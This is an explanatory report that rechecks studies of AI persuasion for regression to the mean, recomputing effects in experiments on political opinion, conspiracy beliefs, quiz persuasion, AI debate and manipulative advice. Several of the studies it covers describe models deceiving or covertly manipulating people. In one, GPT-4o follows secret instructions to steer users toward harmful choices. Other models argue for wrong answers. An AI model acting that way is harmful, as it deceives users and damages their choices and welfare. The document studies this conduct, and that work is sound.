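The activations also helped to predict which answers would lose at least a point when a cue was present. On three benchmarks not used to find the directions, the prediction ranked an answer that lost a point above one that didn't 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model that read only the text. Some of that advantage may come from regression to the mean. The activations may signal that the judge is about to give a low second score, which is more likely to be a fall from the first even if the cue did nothing. Running the same prediction on answers scored twice without a cue would show how much of the 82% is due to this.

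## Do the findings on AI persuading people survive correction?

The main findings that AI can change people's minds still hold after correcting for regression to the mean, because the experiments compared people the AI tried to persuade with a control group. The weakest findings come from measuring how far each person's answer moved in any direction, or from comparing a group's change with zero.

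### Why strong believers later report weaker beliefs

People who rate their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 rarely give exactly the same number twice. Few have a number in mind, so their answers depend partly on what they were just thinking about and where they leave the slider. Suppose people's lasting beliefs average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each answer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10, which gives a reliability of 0.8. If a researcher recruits only people who first answer 70 or more, their first answers will average about 82 and their second answers about 76 (calculated here, ignoring the ends of the scale). Their belief will appear to fall by about 6 points even though nobody tried to persuade them.

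Regression to the mean can be much smaller when the two questions come minutes apart, because people remember their first answer. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) split its control group by first rating to check for this. Neither half's ratings changed significantly within five minutes, but about two weeks later, the ratings of controls who had started above 5 had fallen significantly. A control group that answers only on the first day therefore can't be used to correct follow-up results for regression to the mean.

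The chatbot's immediate effect survives correction, but how much of it lasted is undetermined. The study concludes that the effect lasted, because people whom the chatbot had persuaded to lower their ratings kept them low while the control group's high ratings fell. That fall narrowed the gap between the groups, so a significant difference in how much their ratings changed doesn't show that the effect lasted. The gap that remains at the follow-up is a better test.

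Most persuasion experiments have some protection against these errors. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that many include a group that receives no message, to measure how attitudes change without one.

### Political opinions in the UK

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political opinion, talked with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statements again. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues.

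The researchers measured persuasion as the average final opinion in the treatment group minus that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the newest models, the effect ranged from 8.6 points on a 100-point scale for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 11.8 points for a March 2025 version. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

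The finding survives correction because regression to the mean can't produce these effects. The researchers didn't recruit people for holding extreme opinions, and this calculation doesn't use the first rating.

A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, or roughly 4 points out of an initial 10 (calculated here from the published percentages). The lasting effect also survives correction, since the loss came from the effect fading over time and not from a statistical correction.

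Selection may have affected another part of the study, in which the researchers trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This training made the models only 0.3 points more persuasive, which was not a significant gain. Because of the winner's curse, some of the 9,000 conversations were probably no more persuasive than average. Using a reward model to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. That gain survives correction because the researchers measured it on new participants instead of relying on the reward model's predictions.

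### Conversations with conspiracy believers

Selection is a more serious concern in research on conspiracy theories, because researchers recruit believers. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it with evidence chosen for that person, while a control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

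The journal *Science* later learned of problems with the paper's data. According to Phelan, who summarized them for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data set. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data with screened samples of 748 and 1,346 people. The reduction is still about 20% among the 2,044 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation.

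A newer study, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), gives enough detail to check how much regression to expect. It recruited believers in the same way and kept only those who rated their belief at 50 or more. In its second experiment, 336 people discussed their theory with GPT-5.2, and 203 controls discussed firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.

Belief fell by 14.6 points in the first group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and by 1.4 points among the controls. The adjusted difference was 13.1 points (95% credible interval 9.7 to 16.5). Among people who started above 50, 23.1% of those who discussed their theory ended below it, compared with 1.5% of controls. The researchers included the control group to test for regression to the mean, and they conclude that it doesn't explain the effect.

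The small fall among controls makes sense because the cutoff removed only 126 of the 1,167 people who reached that step, those who had rated their belief below 50. If all 126 had answered 0, the average before the cutoff would have been about 72. So even if the ratings were pure noise, the remaining group's average could have fallen only from 80.7 to about 72, or less than 9 points. This report's calculation assumes that people removed at later steps had the same average as those who stayed.

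The immediate effect of the conversations about conspiracy theories survives correction. More people dropped out of these conversations (5.1%) than out of the control conversations (2.4%), but the effect was still 12.5 points when the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unchanged.

The lasting effect in the 2024 study also survives correction. About 78% of each group answered the first follow-up, so regression over those days would have affected both. A control conversation can't rule out that some people lowered their ratings to please the researchers, but that is a separate problem from regression.

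Control groups also matter for claims about the strongest believers, whose ratings have the most room to regress. The new study's first experiment had no control group that held an unrelated conversation, so its finding that belief fell even in the most convinced fifth is weak evidence by itself. In the second experiment, which is a better test, the difference between treated people and controls did not vary significantly with how strongly people believed at the start (p = 0.56), so the claim that strong believers also change their minds survives.

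The first experiment also tested an AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Belief fell by 3.8 points, which was significantly different from zero, but zero is the wrong comparison for people selected by a cutoff. Subtracting the 1.4-point fall among the later controls leaves 2.4 points, which is not significant even when only the uncertainty in the 3.8-point figure is counted (calculated here). It is therefore unclear whether persuasion without facts had any effect. The finding that it worked less well than persuasion with facts survives, because both groups had passed the same cutoff and their falls in belief differed by 7.2 points.

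Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used a similar design in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a preregistered test with 1,224 believers and two control conditions. Belief fell relative to the controls, so this finding also survives correction.

A control group helps less if the first measurement comes after the groups have already diverged. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on training people to work with an AI assistant, participants first reported their beliefs after a task that had frustrated the treatment group. That group's beliefs then rose more than the control group's. After covariance adjustment for the lower starting point, no difference was significant, so the claim that the later training changed beliefs does not survive. The researchers concluded that the treatment group had probably just recovered.

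### What an average absolute change means

Some studies report how far people's answers moved, ignoring direction. This number can be large even if nobody's belief changed, because upward and downward noise do not cancel.

Suppose each answer has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average absolute value of a normal variable with a mean of zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so:

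expected absolute change = √2 × σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π ≈ 1.13σ

With 10 points of noise, people's answers will move up or down by an average of 11.3 points without any persuasion. If a chatbot also raised everyone's belief by 5 points, that average would increase only to 12.0 (calculated here).

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, report an average absolute change of 15.8 points. In their experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health or relationships. In some conversations, the model had secret instructions to steer the user toward a harmful position, such as spending more or relying on the AI for emotional support. In others, it secretly promoted a beneficial position or had instructions to stay neutral. In half of the groups, the model had personal details about the participants.

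Noise of 14 points per answer would produce the observed average absolute change of 15.8 without any persuasion. That average also includes the people who talked with the neutral assistant. The table shows average shifts with their direction. In the first two rows, a positive number means movement toward the assistant's secret goal.

| Assistant's instructions | With personal details | Without personal details |
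|---|---|---|
| Steer toward a harmful position | +10.4 | +9.7 |
| Steer toward a beneficial position | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| Stay neutral | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The individual shifts varied about equally in all six groups, with standard deviations of 20.5 to 23.3 points. If the shifts were normally distributed, the average absolute change would be only about 0.6 points larger with a secret goal than with a neutral assistant (calculated here). The 15.8-point figure therefore fails as a measure of manipulation. Some of the movement in the neutral groups may be real, since ordinary advice can also change someone's mind, but secret instructions didn't cause it.

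Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. The average absolute change was again 15.8 points, which they present as evidence that the findings apply to other models. But if this number mostly reflects variation in people's answers, it should be similar whichever model people talk to. It is unknown whether Gemini steers people as much as GPT-4o does.

The directional results are more informative. People who talked with the harmful assistant moved an average of 10.0 points toward its goal, compared with 1.4 for those who talked with the neutral assistant. The difference is 8.6 points, or 11.5 if the neutral groups' shift should count in the opposite direction (both differences were calculated for this report). The study didn't select people by their first ratings, so its finding that harmful secret instructions steered users survives correction.

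The study's broader comparison is less secure. It reports an average shift of 5.83 points across all four groups with a secret goal, which would be 4.4 points more than in the neutral groups. But the average of the four group figures in the table is only about 4.2 points if the groups were equal in size, as the published statistics suggest. The lower figure also fits the study's overall average shift of 3.3 points. The difference from the neutral groups would then be 2.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 5.7 (calculated here). It is therefore unclear whether secret goals in general shift beliefs more than neutral advice does.

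It is also unclear whether harmful goals are inherently more persuasive. Shen and colleagues point out that people may already have agreed with the beneficial positions, which would have left their ratings less room to rise.

Regression to the mean also affects the study's claim that language models can predict how a conversation will change someone's belief. GPT-4o's predictions correlated best with the actual changes, at 0.46. But the models saw each person's first rating as well as the conversation. If only noise changed the ratings, predicting that high ones will fall and low ones will rise would give a correlation of 0.32 at a rating reliability of 0.8, or 0.45 at 0.6. We can't tell how much the conversations improved the models' predictions without comparing them with predictions based on the first rating alone.

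### AI against paid human persuaders

Researchers can avoid regression to the mean by asking each question only once. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, recruited 1,242 Americans for an online quiz with ten two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who could win a £10 bonus for being persuasive. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

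Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. Because the persuader's answer was assigned at random, someone who ignored the persuader would choose it about half the time. Claude's effect was therefore about 17.5 percentage points and the human persuaders' about 10 (calculated here).

The group that took the quiz alone provides a baseline for each direction:

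| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people chose that answer 45.7% of the time, but many would have chosen it anyway. The 15.1-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of deception. The finding that Claude could move people toward both right and wrong answers holds after correction.

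Claude's advantage over human persuaders also survives correction, both overall (7.6 points) and when arguing for the wrong answer (10.3 points). Its advantage when arguing for the right answer was only 3.5 points. That shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer significant after the researchers removed 12 questions that over 90% of solo quiz takers had answered correctly, but it grew to 4.3 points when they left out questions about future events. It is therefore unclear whether Claude is better than people at arguing for the right answer.

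The check that removed easy questions introduces a small selection problem. About 33 solo quiz takers answered each question (calculated here), so solo accuracy on some of the 12 removed questions was probably above 90% by luck. Removing them makes the solo group look slightly less accurate on the remaining questions than it really was, which makes honest persuasion look more helpful and deception less harmful. It doesn't affect the comparison between Claude and human persuaders, which doesn't use the solo answers as a baseline.

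### Debates in front of judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether AI arguments help people judge claims about COVID-19. From a pool of 650 people, they chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones. The judges decided whether a claim was true, read arguments from GPT-4o over three rounds, and decided again. The arguments came either from a debate, in which two copies of the model argued for opposite sides, or from a "consultancy", in which one copy argued for a single side that was wrong about half the time.

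The researchers selected the judges on their general views, not on their first verdicts about these claims, so the selection shouldn't change their average accuracy. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

The study reports a 10-point advantage for debate, based on final accuracy alone. Judges in the debates were already slightly more accurate before they read any arguments, so the advantage is 8.3 points when measured by change in accuracy (calculated here). Among judges with mainstream views, this correction reduces the advantage only slightly, from 15.2 to 14.4 points. Among skeptical judges, it reduces the advantage from 4.7 to 2.0 points. Even the larger figure wasn't significant, so it is unclear whether debate helps them.

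The published averages imply that all 68 judges took part in consultancies but only about 51 in debates (calculated here), so some of debate's remaining advantage could also come from differences between the two groups of judges. No group reconsidered a claim without reading AI arguments, so the study doesn't show whether debate helps more than further thought.

In the consultancies, judges changed their first verdict 60% of the time when the adviser disagreed with it, and 14% of the time when the adviser happened to agree. Both rates are calculated here from the published results. The 14% shows that people change their verdicts even when nobody argues against them, but it isn't a pure measure of noise, because supportive arguments could have strengthened some verdicts and raised doubts about others.

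The finding that a single AI adviser can steer people, even toward false claims, survives correction. The adviser's side was nearly independent of the judge's first verdict, much as in a counterbalanced experiment. At the start, 50% of the verdicts matched the adviser's position, and by the end 73% did (calculated here). Most judges whose adviser disagreed with them switched to its side, although the paper states that disagreement often triggered resistance.

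### The 120-participant experiment

In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people 12 tasks in which an AI offered advice. Some advice was neutral, and some invoked experts, created urgency, claimed that most people agreed, or appealed to the common good. Everyone saw both kinds in a balanced order, and the researchers didn't select anyone by an earlier score. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the average difference between neutral and manipulative advice.

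The main outcome was a "vulnerability" index from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 after neutral advice and 0.46 to 0.58 after manipulative advice, depending on the technique. The index also rose with the strength of the manipulation, which noise wouldn't produce. The difference survives, but the reported effect size shrinks. The paper gives a partial η² of 0.41, meaning that the type of advice explains 41% of the variance left after removing stable differences between people. Its own test statistic, F(4, 476) = 28.41, implies a much smaller share:

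partial η² = (4 × 28.41) / (4 × 28.41 + 476) = 0.19

What the index measures is less clear. It combines how often people followed the advice, how emotional they became, and one minus a measure of their trust in AI. Someone who noticed the manipulation, rejected the advice and trusted the AI less could therefore receive a higher vulnerability score. The published tables give only the combined index, so readers cannot tell how much more often people followed manipulative advice.

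The researchers also measured how much of the effect remained after a week. Their persistence index was 0.47 to 0.61 for manipulative advice, but 0.32 for neutral advice, which contained no manipulation. Subtracting that baseline leaves 0.15 to 0.29 (calculated here), which reduces the estimated lasting effect by at least half.

The paper's final claim is that manipulation spreads from person to person. Participants read anonymous accounts of earlier participants' decisions, and a network model estimated how much those accounts influenced them. The experiment didn't compare participants who read accounts from manipulated people with participants who read accounts from people given only neutral advice. Without that comparison, the model can't separate the spread of manipulation from the ordinary influence of reading someone else's opinion, so the claim is undetermined.
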